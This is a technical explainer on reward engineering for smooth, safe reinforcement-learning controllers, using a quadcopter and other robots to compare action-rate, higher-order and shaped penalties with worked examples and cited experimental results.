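# Reward engineering for smooth and safe learned controllers, and the prior knowledge it requires

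## Learned controllers and the behaviour that goes wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller runs a machine, usually a simulated one, while a formula written by the designer scores each moment of the run. A training algorithm then adjusts the controller so that later runs score higher. Engineers have trained controllers for drones, walking robots and robot hands this way, often for machines too complicated to control with a law worked out on paper. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, describes reinforcement learning as optimal control for systems whose dynamics are unknown.

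Many of these controllers do the task but behave badly while doing it. They switch motors back and forth many times a second, draw far more power than the job needs, wear out hardware or put the machine at risk. The usual remedy is reward engineering, in which the designer adds hand-written terms to the reward to penalise bad behaviour, then adjusts the size of those terms until training gives the wanted result. To do this, the designer must be able to measure the bad behaviour and have some idea of how heavily to penalise it.

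### A drone as the running example

A small neural network can control a drone with four propellers. The pilot commands a rate of rotation about each of three axes, and a gyroscope measures the actual rates. Many times a second, the network takes in the difference, called the rotation error, and outputs a power level for each motor. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained and flew such controllers in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*.

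The *state* is the full condition of the drone and its surroundings, including the spin of each propeller, the battery charge and the wind. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the controller, here the rotation error. The *action* is the set of four motor levels sent at one time step. The *policy* is the function that turns observations into actions, here the network. "Policy" and "learned controller" mean the same thing throughout. Research papers often use s for both state and observation, as do the formulas below.

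The *reward*, r, is the score for one time step. The simplest reward for the drone is the size of the rotation error with a minus sign in front. Training maximises the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on:

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state, V(s), or from taking a particular action in a state, Q(s, a). The function is not known in advance, so the training algorithm estimates it by fitting a second network, the critic, to the data collected so far. In actor-critic methods, the algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. The designer's reward therefore shapes the policy only through this learned estimate.

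A PID controller, the standard classical alternative, needs none of this. For each axis it computes

command = K_P·(error) + K_I·(sum of past errors) + K_D·(rate of change of the error)

and a fixed rule converts the three commands into four motor levels. An engineer picks the three gains K, and they determine how strongly the command responds to any change in the error. A neural network has thousands of adjustable weights, and nothing in its construction forces two nearly equal errors to produce nearly equal motor levels. The designer of a PID controller sets the response itself. The designer of a learned controller sets the score and has to accept whatever response training finds.

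### The faults

In drone test flights by Mysore and colleagues, a tuned PID controller missed the commanded rotation rate by 5.01 degrees per second on average and drew 8.07 amps. The best policy from Neuroflight, an earlier project that used elaborate hand-built rewards, tracked the pilot about as well, with an average error of 5.19 degrees per second, but drew 22.87 amps, nearly three times the current. The main cause of the difference is *action oscillation*, which is unnecessary, rapid back-and-forth change in the controller's commands. It often comes with over-actuation, meaning more motor effort than the task requires. On the drone, the oscillation could overheat the motors or make the aircraft unflyable.

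In other cases, the damage accumulates more slowly. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) lists shortened component life, excessive wear and, in severe cases, safety problems. Some unsafe motion appears only outside normal operation. In *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (2024), Christmann, Luo and colleagues lifted a four-legged robot off the ground or flipped it over, and ordinary policies issued sudden bursts of high-frequency commands. They declined to run one policy on the robot at all, a handstand controller trained without random variation in the simulator, because they feared it would damage the hardware.

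The fault occurs in more than a few unlucky training runs. *Athena-WBC* (2026) describes a controller that makes a humanoid robot reproduce recorded human movement, and tests a version trained without its smoothness mechanisms. That version's actions had more high-frequency energy than the baseline controller's on 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips.

### Why a high-scoring policy can be a rough one

A reward that measures only tracking error does not directly penalize oscillation, and the physics of the machine can keep oscillation from having much effect on that error. Because a drone's body has inertia, flicking a motor between zero and full power a hundred times a second may turn the airframe by almost the same amount as holding the motor at half power, so the two policies get almost the same return. In *DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026), policies with similar returns also differed widely in oscillation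 on a simulated pendulum, a standard benchmark. The policies were trained with TD3, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. The plain version had an average return of −157.6 and a version with a smoother critic had −154.5, a negligible difference given the spread between runs. On a measure of oscillation explained below, the plain version scored 2.308 and the other 0.410.

Indifference to oscillation would explain why training sometimes produces a rough policy. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, give a reason to expect one. They draw on work from the 1950s and 1960s, in which control theorists showed that the fastest way to bring many machines to a target is to push as hard as possible in one direction and then in the other. Engineers call this bang-bang control.

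The argument runs as follows. Let the state s change at the rate f(s) + g(s)·a, where the action a lies between −1 and 1. Let the designer want the largest total over time of r(s) − c(a), in which r scores the state and c is a cost on effort. By Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard theorem of optimal control, the best action at each instant is the one that maximises

r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)·a)

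Here p measures how much a small change in the state would add to the score still to come. The action appears in this expression only in the cost c(a) and in the product of a with k, where k = p·g(s).

With no penalty on effort, the only part of the objective that depends on the action is k·a. This is linear in a, so the best action is 1 when k is positive and −1 when k is negative. When k is exactly zero, all actions are equally good. With a penalty of |a|, the best action is zero while k lies between −1 and 1, and full power in one direction or the other outside that range. With a penalty of a², the quantity to maximise is k·a − a², which peaks at a = k/2 (cut off at the limits), so the best action varies gradually with the state. A designer who wants moderate commands therefore has to choose the penalty's shape as well as include one.

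The derivation assumes continuous time, no random disturbances and an action whose effect enters linearly, so it does not strictly apply to trained networks, but the experiments agree with it fairly well. Seyde and colleagues took four learning algorithms whose policies usually draw each action from a bell curve, and restricted the policies to the two extreme actions. On most of the simulated tasks, the restricted policies did about as well as the originals. On the finger-spinning, two-legged and four-legged tasks, the original policies also mostly used the extremes, though they could use the whole range. On a cart-and-pole task whose reward did include a penalty for effort, the policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up and near-zero actions to balance it. They suggest that robot dynamics smooth out the jumps in the command, which would explain why the simulated robots came to no harm.

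### A task with one number in it

A toy problem from Mysore and colleagues shows that bang-bang theory does not cover every case. The controller has a position c and a goal g, and it observes the error s = g − c. Its action a moves it to c + a. There is no inertia, no noise and no gap between simulator and reality. The ideal policy is a = s, which removes the whole error in one step. On a graph of action against error, this policy is a straight diagonal line.

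The trained policies looked more like a switch, with a large positive action for nearly any positive error and a large negative action for nearly any negative one. Suppose a policy always outputs +1 when the error is positive and −1 when it is negative, and the goal starts 0.2 above the position. The policy outputs +1 and overshoots, leaving an error of −0.8. It then outputs −1 and returns to the start, where the error is 0.2 again. It repeats these two actions forever, while the ideal policy would output 0.2 once and then zero.

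This switch scores lower than a = s under any reward based on tracking error, so what the reward leaves out cannot fully explain the behaviour. Mysore and colleagues suspect that policies learn the oscillation early in training and then cannot escape it through small adjustments. They plotted the result for TD3 and report similar behaviour from the other algorithms they tried.

Errors in the learned value function offer one account of how that could happen. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, ask how far the critic's favourite action moves when the state changes slightly. For a single state variable and a single action, the answer is

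change in best action per unit change in state = −Q_sa / Q_aa

The numerator measures how quickly the critic's preferred direction of improvement changes with the state. The denominator measures how sharply the critic's rating peaks at the best action. If the peak is nearly flat, a slight change in the ratings can move the best action a long way. On the pendulum, the direction in which a TD3 critic pushed the policy reversed between consecutive time steps 25.4% of the time. Training the critic to be steadier, without changing the policy's update rule, reduced this to 2.3% and lowered the oscillation score from 1.590 to 0.351 with no loss of return. This is good evidence that the unsteady critic caused the oscillation on the pendulum. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the same treatment barely changed the reversals (35.5% to 33.3%) and reduced oscillation only modestly.

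The formula also requires the critic's value estimate to have a proper peak strictly inside the allowed range of actions. On five of the six tasks, unmodified critics had the curvature for such a peak in only 14 to 47% of visited states. Lee and colleagues add that policies in such benchmarks rarely choose actions at the limits of the range. This is hard to reconcile with what Seyde and colleagues observed, although the two groups used different tasks and mostly different algorithms. The bang-bang argument probably applies to policies whose best action lies at a limit, and the explanation based on the critic's geometry to those whose best action lies between the limits.

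Exploration has a mixed effect on smoothness. During training the algorithm adds randomness to the actions to discover better ones, and extreme actions explore well because they carry the machine further. Seyde and colleagues found that policies limited to extreme actions learned faster on tasks with rare rewards. When the researchers also penalised effort on those tasks, policies that could choose small actions learned to save effort and never found the reward. Yet Mysore and colleagues found that SAC and PPO, two algorithms that train a random policy, tended to give smoother controllers than TD3, whose policy is deterministic. On the pendulum, SAC scored 0.0093 for oscillation and TD3 scored 0.0439, with similar returns. They guess that the random policies explore more thoroughly. Developers normally switch the randomness off for deployment, so it affects the finished drone only indirectly.

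### From the simulator to the machine

Real sensors add noise, and a steep policy amplifies it. If a motor command changes by 10 units for each unit of rotation error, a flicker of 0.01 in the gyroscope reading becomes a flicker of 0.1 in the motor command. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) connect this with errors in the critic's value estimate, which tend to produce a policy with extreme outputs that observation noise turns into jitter. In *LipsNet++*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) name observation noise and a non-smooth policy as the two fundamental causes of fluctuating actions.

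In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train policies on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, then added noise of up to half of each sensor reading's normal variation. The policies oscillated even with perfect sensors, with an oscillation score of 1.162. The noise raised the score to 1.936 and halved the return.

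The reality gap, the difference between the simulator used for training and the real machine, makes the problem worse. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the Neuroflight policies overfitted to the simulated dynamics. In their figures, however, the policy was already eleven times rougher than the PID controller in simulation, where there were no real motors to heat. Both controllers' oscillation scores rose by about a third in flight, so the gap was probably not the main problem in that case. Another policy from the same experiments was very smooth in simulation but about twenty times rougher in flight, so a smooth simulated run is weak evidence of a smooth flight.

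### Measuring smoothness

Most of this research uses a score that Mysore and colleagues introduced. It starts from the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a recorded signal into pure waves of different frequencies. The score is

Sm = (2 / (n·f_s)) · Σ M_i·f_i

where f_s is the sampling frequency (the number of commands recorded per second), n is the number of waves in the split, f_i is the frequency of wave number i, and M_i is its amplitude. The sum runs over all n waves. A signal sampled f_s times a second cannot reveal frequencies above f_s/2, so multiplying f_i by 2/f_s puts every frequency on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is then the average over all the waves of amplitude times scaled frequency, and lower means smoother.

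Suppose a motor command is recorded 100 times a second for one second, which gives n = 50 waves, at 1, 2, and so on up to 50 hertz. A slow command swings by 0.5 either side of its middle value twice a second. Only one wave has any amplitude, and

Sm = 2/(50·100) × 0.5 × 2 = 0.0004

A fast command with the same swing, 40 times a second, gives

Sm = 2/(50·100) × 0.5 × 40 = 0.008

The fast command scores twenty times higher. But a 40-hertz buzz with a swing of only 0.025 would score 0.0004, the same as the large slow movement. A motor stuck at full power scores zero, because a constant command does not oscillate. The score measures only oscillation, so a designer who cares about effort or danger needs other measurements.

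Scores from different tasks are not comparable, as Mysore and colleagues warn. A pendulum and a walking robot have different ranges of command, and the robot has to move its legs back and forth to walk. The score also depends on the control rate, although Christmann and colleagues call it independent of the rate. The same 2-hertz movement gets a lower score when the controller runs at 200 steps a second than at 100, because 2 hertz is a smaller fraction of the maximum frequency.

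Even for the same task, different papers can disagree enormously. These are the scores that five of them give for the simulated pendulum with no smoothing method applied:

| Source | PPO | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mysore and colleagues | 0.0093 | 0.0439 |
| Christmann and colleagues | 0.77 | – |
| Ahn and colleagues | 0.469 | – |
| Lee and colleagues | – | 1.590 |
| Ko and colleagues | – | 2.308 |

The later figures are roughly 35 to 80 times the earliest ones, a difference far too large for training quality to explain. The most likely cause is the scaling of M_i. Standard Fourier transform software returns amplitudes that grow with the number of samples unless the user divides by that number. In the worked example, the undivided amplitudes would be 50 times larger, and the slow command would score 0.02 instead of 0.0004. The printed formula doesn't show which version a paper used. Smaller differences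 remain even between groups that share code. Ko and colleagues built on the software of Lee and colleagues but got 2.308, compared with 1.590, each from five training runs. Only comparisons within the same paper and task are reasonably reliable.

### Why not filter the output?

Engineers normally smooth a jittery signal with a filter, which blends each new command with earlier ones. Mysore and colleagues tried this on the toy problem with a well-trained network and a stationary goal, using filters they had tuned to work well with a PID controller. A median filter and an exponential moving average, which gives recent commands more weight, caused slight overshoot and oscillation. A finite impulse response filter, which takes a weighted sum of a fixed number of recent commands, caused a complete loss of control.

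Even the policy a = s, which is ideal when the position responds to commands immediately, can fail this way if a filter delays the response. For example, the filter might move the position by the plain average of the last five commands. If the error starts at 1, the first command is 1, but only a fifth of it gets through. The error is still 0.8, so the policy sends another large command, and then another. When the error reaches zero, the average still contains the old positive commands, so the position overshoots the goal. The error swings to −0.81, then to +0.84, then to −0.88, and the swings keep growing.

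The failure in this example is not specific to neural networks, since a proportional controller with the same gain would fail identically. But an engineer who adds a filter to a PID controller can then lower its gain, whereas a trained network has no equivalent setting. If the filter is added before training, the effect of an action depends on earlier actions that the policy does not observe. In preliminary tests by Mysore and colleagues, policies trained this way failed to learn at all. Adding the history of past states to the observation helped on simple tasks but not on the drone. Christmann and colleagues are more favourable, describing filters as effective and common in robotics. They too note, however, that the policy needs a record of past actions and observations, which requires a larger network, and that its unfiltered commands can oscillate even more than before.

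## How a penalty in the reward changes the controller

A filter alters commands after the policy has chosen them, while reward engineering acts earlier, on the score that determines which policy training produces. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, use "reward engineering" for the whole process of creating a reward function and "reward shaping" for extra rewards that make a task easier to learn, though they note that "shaping" is the more common name for both. The distinction matters for smooth control because a reward change intended to make a motor quieter is supposed to change the best policy, whereas one intended only to speed up learning is not.

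### From the score to the motors

Suppose the designer of the drone controller subtracts an *action-rate penalty* for each motor, λ·(a_t − a_{t−1})², from the reward at every time step. Here a_t is the motor's new command, a_{t−1} is its previous one, and λ is the penalty's weight. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 per step for a motor that switches between 0 and 1 at every step, and zero for a motor that stays at 0.5.

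These penalties add up in the return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 at every step forever lowers the return by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If only one of two policies with almost the same tracking error incurs this penalty, their returns, which were nearly equal under the original reward, now differ by 10 for each motor.

That difference has little effect on the policy until the critic has learned it. Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control*, set out the learning rule for Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms. After each step, the algorithm works out how far its old estimate was off, then corrects a fraction α of the error:

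δ = r + γ·(highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α·δ

Suppose the estimate for flicking the motor is −2, the best estimate in the next state is −1.9, and the tracking error makes the reward −0.05. Without a penalty, δ = −0.05 − 1.881 + 2 = 0.069, so the estimate for flicking goes up. The penalty lowers the reward to −0.15 and δ to −0.031, so the estimate goes down. As training continues, the next state's estimate also falls, so penalties at later steps lower the current estimate too.

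The policy changes only after the critic's estimates do, because it follows them. PPO combines these estimates with rewards recorded over a stretch of the run, so it depends on the critic somewhat less than TD3 does. With either algorithm, an unsteady critic can produce a rough policy even if the penalty is well chosen.

An action-rate penalty also couples consecutive time steps. Each command appears in two penalty terms, one for its difference from the previous command and one for its difference from the next, so undoing a jump lowers the return just as making it does. The policy generally has to observe its previous command to account for this.

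### What designers penalise

These are the common terms, before the designer multiplies each by its weight. ‖·‖² is the sum of squares over all motors or joints, τ is torque, and q̇_j is the speed of joint j.

| Term | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|
| Action size | ‖a_t‖² |
| Action rate (first difference) | ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖² |
| Second difference | ‖a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}‖² |
| Third difference | ‖a_t − 3a_{t−1} + 3a_{t−2} − a_{t−3}‖² |
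| Torque | ‖τ‖² |
| Torque near the limit | max(\|τ\| − 0.8·τ_max, 0) |
| Mechanical power | Σ \|q̇_j·τ_j\| |

Designers usually combine several penalties. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run with penalties on the first and second differences of the action, on torque, and on torque above 80% of the limit. For robot arms, *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) penalises the action, its change and the change in joint velocity, using each vector's length rather than its square.

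The size of the action is a good proxy for effort only on some machines. A drone's action is a motor level, so a large action uses a lot of power. The humanoid's action is a set of target joint angles, which a separate low-level controller turns into torques. Penalising the size of these angles mainly pulls the robot towards whatever pose is defined as zero, so a designer who wants to save energy needs the torque or power term.

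Weights from different papers are also hard to compare. Jeon and colleagues give their action-rate penalty a weight of 0.001, but they divide the change in action by the time step before squaring it. At 100 steps a second, this multiplies the squared change by 10,000, so their weight is equivalent to a weight of 10 on the squared change itself.

The first, second and third differences charge for different kinds of movement. With a weight of 1, simple commands cost the following:

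| Command | Size | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held at 1, per step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rising by 0.1 a step, per step | grows | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating between −1 and 1, per step | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| One jump from 0 to 1, total for the jump | – | 1 | 2 | 6 |

An action-rate penalty is zero while a motor is stuck at full power, and a second-difference penalty is zero both then and when the command rises at a steady rate. If the command is a sine wave of frequency f, each round of differencing multiplies its amplitude by 2·sin(πf/f_s), where f_s is the number of steps per second. This factor is below 1 when f is under f_s/6 and above 1 when f is higher. At 100 steps per second, it is about 0.13 for a 2-hertz movement and 1.9 for a 40-hertz buzz. So at equal weights, a higher-order penalty penalizes slow movements less and fast ones much more.

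### Paying for calm with accuracy

The smallest useful example has one step and one number. The error is e, the action a removes that much of it, and the reward is

−(e − a)² − λa²

The slope of this reward with respect to a is 2(e − a) − 2λa, which is zero at

a = e/(1 + λ)

For an error of 1, the best action depends on the weight as follows:

| λ | Best action | Error left over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
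| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The policy divides every error by 1 + λ, so it also responds less to noise. At λ = 9, a fluctuation of 0.01 in the measured error changes the command by only 0.001, but the policy leaves nine tenths of the real error uncorrected.

Over many steps, the effect on tracking depends on which penalty the designer chose. Suppose a drone needs a steady command of 1 to hold its attitude against the wind, and the tracking error at each step is 1 − a. An action-size penalty with λ = 9 applies for as long as the drone holds the command, so the best policy settles at 0.1 and leaves an error of 0.9 while the wind blows. An action-rate penalty with the same weight applies only when the command changes. Without discounting, the best first command is about 0.28, and the remaining error is then multiplied by about 0.72 at each step, falling below 0.1 after seven steps.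 The action-rate penalty causes a delay instead of a permanent error, which is a good reason to prefer it wherever the task requires sustained effort.

A short argument extends the trade to any task and any penalty. Let T be a policy's return on the task alone and C its total penalty before weighting. Let policy 1 be the best one at weight λ₁ and policy 2 the best at a larger weight λ₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

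T₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ T₂ − λ₁C₂

T₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ T₁ − λ₂C₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₂ is no larger than C₁. The first line then implies that T₁ is at least as large as T₂. Raising the weight therefore never increases the best policy's penalised quantity or its task performance. Training only finds approximations to the best policy, so experimental results sometimes break this rule.

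### Why potential-based shaping does not help

There is a way of adding reward that costs nothing in task performance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let the designer assign any number Φ(s) to each state, called its potential, and add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. They proved that this never changes which policy is best. (*Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975.) The proof comes down to a cancellation in the return:

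(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ·(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²·(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potential of the starting state s₀ remains. The policy does not affect s₀, so the addition shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking. This argument holds only if either the potentials stay bounded and the discount factor is below 1, or every run ends in a state with zero potential.

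Klassen's lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), gives an example of what can happen without the cancellation. A task has a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal, plus a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back give 2 − 1 = 1, so moving back and forth forever yields more reward than reaching the goal. With a potential, each step back would lose the 3 gained by the step forward. Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The rider learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

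The potential does affect the speed of learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that has the potential added to its initial value estimates. A good potential therefore speeds up learning in the same way as better initial estimates.

A smoothness penalty has to improve the returns of smooth policies relative to rough ones, which potential-based shaping cannot do. If a smooth and a rough policy get equal returns, shaping leaves them equal, and if the rough policy is ahead, it stays ahead. A designer also cannot rewrite an action-rate penalty as a potential. If the state includes the last command, and a motor command goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 while nothing else changes, the undiscounted potential differences add up to zero, but the penalty adds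 up to 2λ.

*Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that in language-model training, added reward terms that depend on the action need not cancel, so they may change the best policy. Action dependence alone is not quite the obstacle, though, because the theorem has been extended to potentials that depend on both state and action, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes. That paper also describes a 2015 method for converting any reward into potential form, which researchers showed in 2022 could still change the best policy. Even a conversion that always preserved the best policy would not help here, because the penalty could then no longer favour the smooth policy.

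Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of addition may make the best policy worse at the original task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews further kinds of shaping that preserve the best policy under extra conditions. A smoothness penalty can also be harmless, but there is no guarantee that it will be.

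Jeon and colleagues put only the terms for body orientation, height and leg posture in their humanoid's reward into potential form, and left the penalties on action changes and torque as they were. The potentials barely sped up learning, but the result was much less sensitive to their weights than with ordinary posture rewards. To keep training stable, they had to set γ to 1 in the potential term while the algorithm used 0.99, so the exact guarantee no longer holds.

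### Penalties on higher-order changes

In *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025) compared penalties on the first, second and third differences of the action. They trained PPO policies for a million steps on four simulated tasks: a running two-legged "cheetah", the one-legged Hopper, a reaching arm and a lunar lander. Each penalty had a weight of 0.1, and each result is an average of five training runs. They measured roughness as the standard deviation of the action's third difference. Each cell below gives the task score, then the roughness.

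| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1052 / 6.81 | 1977 / 8.01 | −6 / 0.158 | 204 / 2.52 |
| First difference | 990 / 2.81 | 1711 / 2.57 | −4 / 0.144 | 102 / 2.22 |
| Second difference | 937 / 1.73 | 1577 / 2.83 | −5 / 0.143 | 185 / 1.50 |
| Third difference | 725 / 1.44 | 1379 / 1.82 | −5 / 0.097 | 230 / 1.05 |

The third-order penalty gave the smoothest policy on every task, reducing roughness by 39 to 79%. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that it offers the best trade-off between smoothness and performance, with a modest loss of performance on some tasks. Scores fell by about 30% on HalfCheetah and Hopper, however, which seems more than modest. The HalfCheetah drop is well outside the spread between runs. The Hopper scores vary so much from run to run (1379 ± 845 with the third-order penalty) that they are weak evidence of a loss, and the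 evidence for the lander's apparent improvement is weak for the same reason. Ahmed and colleagues also do not state whether the scores include the penalty itself, which would lower them even if the controller did the task equally well.

The order of the penalty may not explain the difference, for two reasons. First, the roughness measure is the same quantity that the third-order term penalizes. Second, Ahmed and colleagues used equal weights to make the comparison direct, but the same weight gives a larger penalty for fast oscillation at higher orders. At a weight of 0.1, a command that alternates between −1 and 1 incurs a penalty of 0.4 per step at first order, 1.6 at second and 6.4 at third. The third-order policies may be smoother largely because of this heavier penalty.

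*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) shows that a heavier first-order penalty can greatly reduce roughness on its own. For one motion that a simulated character had to reproduce, weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on the change in action reduced the paper's roughness measure from 0.053 to 0.018, 0.010 and 0.005. For walking, the smallest weight had no benefit (0.0032 against 0.0031 without a penalty), and the largest halved the roughness to 0.0015. A fair test of the third-order penalty would therefore tune the weight for each order separately, then compare scores at equal smoothness.

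Ahmed and colleagues also tried their penalties on heating and ventilation in a simulation of a two-zone building, fitted to real data. The third-order penalty reduced equipment switching by 60%. They expect this to reduce energy use and wear, since starting the equipment takes extra power, but they report no measured savings.

### The shape of the penalty

A designer can penalise a change in action, x, using a square, an absolute value, a logarithm or a bounded exponential, and the choice determines which changes the policy avoids. The exponential form adds a bonus of exp(−|x|/σ), which is 1 for no change and falls towards zero for large changes. The penalty is the bonus lost, 1 − exp(−|x|/σ). The table uses σ = 0.5 and natural logarithms.

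| Form | One change of 0.1 | Ten changes of 0.1 | One change of 1 | One change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, x² | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Absolute, \|x\| | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Logarithm, log(1 + \|x\|) | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Exponential, 1 − exp(−\|x\|/σ) | 0.18 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Spreading a change over ten steps cuts the squared penalty to a tenth, which encourages the policy to change its commands gradually. But this penalty is tiny for a small, constant oscillation, which may survive training. The absolute-value penalty is the same however the policy spreads out a change. The logarithmic and exponential penalties are smaller for one large jump than for ten small steps, which suits equipment that should stay at one setting and seldom move.

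The absolute value also creates a dead zone. If the penalty in the one-step example is λ|a| instead of λa², the best action for a positive error e becomes e − λ/2, or zero when e is below λ/2. With λ = 1, an error of 1 still gives an action of 0.5, but an error of 0.4 gives no action, where the squared penalty would give 0.2.

The shape of the tracking term also matters. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, trained simulated cars to follow another car at a set distance. They penalised the spacing error, the commanded acceleration and its rate of change, first using the squares of all three and then their absolute values. With squared penalties, the cars settled 0.27 metres from the set distance. Absolute penalties reduced this error to 0.0029 metres but caused sharp spikes in the rate of change of acceleration.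 Since all three terms were changed together, it is unclear which one caused the spikes.

The 27-centimetre error is a failure of learning, because the optimal trajectory that Wang and colleagues computed for the squared reward ends with an error of less than a micrometre. A squared error is nearly flat close to the target. With their scaling, the 27-centimetre error lowers the reward by about 0.0001 per step, so removing it during training barely increases the reward.

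*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* gives a different reason to prefer the bounded exponential. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) train a four-legged robot with an arm in simulated lunar gravity. When the robot breaks a safety limit, their method multiplies its whole reward by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the violation. If the task earns 1 and the penalties for power and jerky commands subtract 3, the total is −2. A violation with δ = 0.25 raises this to −1.5, so the robot gains by breaking the limit. The researchers therefore replaced every penalty with an exponential bonus for low power or small action changes. The reward is then never negative, so scaling it down cannot raise it.

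Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also object that a violation reduces the penalty for wasted power just when the robot is likely to be wasting it. The exponential form has the same problem, because the factor 1 − δ reduces the bonus for saving power just as much.

Bounded rewards also flatten far from the goal. In the table's example, a policy that changes its commands by 2 at every step earns a bonus of 0.02, and halving the changes raises this only to 0.14. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues faced the same problem with their tracking reward, because the arm starts up to 2.5 metres from its target. A narrow exponential is practically zero at that distance, and a wide one gives almost the same reward for an error of 10 centimetres as for one of 2. They therefore narrow the curve in steps as the error shrinks.

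### Fans in an office building

*Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests the logarithmic and absolute penalties in a simulation of a seven-zone office in Hebei, China, calibrated with data from the real building. Every five minutes, the controller sets each of seven fans to off, low, medium or high, numbered 0 to 3. The reward penalises discomfort, energy use and changes of fan setting. The penalty on changes of fan setting has a weight of 5 in its logarithmic form and 3 in its absolute form.

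They recommend the logarithm for early training, when random exploration causes large changes whose penalty might outweigh the rest of the reward. With the weights they use, this advantage is slight. If every fan picks its setting at random, the logarithmic penalty averages 24.8 per step and the absolute one 26.3. The two differ more on individual changes. The logarithmic form penalizes a move of one setting by 3.5 and a move from off to high by 6.9, while the absolute form penalizes them by 3 and 9.

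The table gives results with no penalty, the logarithmic penalty and the absolute penalty, in that order. Fluctuation is the sum of squared changes in fan setting at each step. MPC (model predictive control) uses a model to plan several steps ahead and replans at each step.

| Controller | Fluctuation | Energy (kWh) | Occupants dissatisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 6.86 → 4.01 → 2.13 | 138.0 → 138.1 → 137.6 | 7.1 → 7.2 → 7.2 |
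| PPO | 9.75 → 6.63 → 4.04 | 154.8 → 158.4 → 159.7 | 12.4 → 13.2 → 13.6 |
| MPC | 10.37 → 7.99 → 4.37 | 156.8 → 167.7 → 171.1 | 13.5 → 13.5 → 16.0 |

The absolute penalty reduced fluctuation more for all three controllers. Part of this advantage probably comes from the fluctuation measure. It squares the changes, so it gives most weight to large jumps, which the absolute form penalizes more.

The controller that Yang and colleagues designed became smoother without using more energy or making occupants less comfortable. It predicts how the building's temperature would develop if the fans stayed as they were, and judges each new setting against that prediction. A building warms and cools slowly, so many fan changes do nothing for comfort, and a controller that recognises them can skip them without loss. Prediction alone is not enough to avoid losses, because the MPC controller used the same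 learned model and had the largest ones, with 9% more energy use and more dissatisfied occupants. PPO's extra energy use is within the spread of its three training runs. All of these figures come from simulation, and the expected reduction in wear on real fans remains untested.

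## The Neuroflight racing drone: hand-built rewards tested in flight

Researchers at Boston University tested hand-built rewards on a real racing drone called NF1, which weighs 432 grams and measures 21 centimetres between diagonally opposite motors. In 2019 and 2020 they trained controllers for it under three schemes. Neuroflight used a reward with five hand-built terms, RE+AL multiplied three simpler terms together, and CAPS combined a plain reward with a separate smoothness penalty on the policy. The flight figures in the opening section come from NF1.

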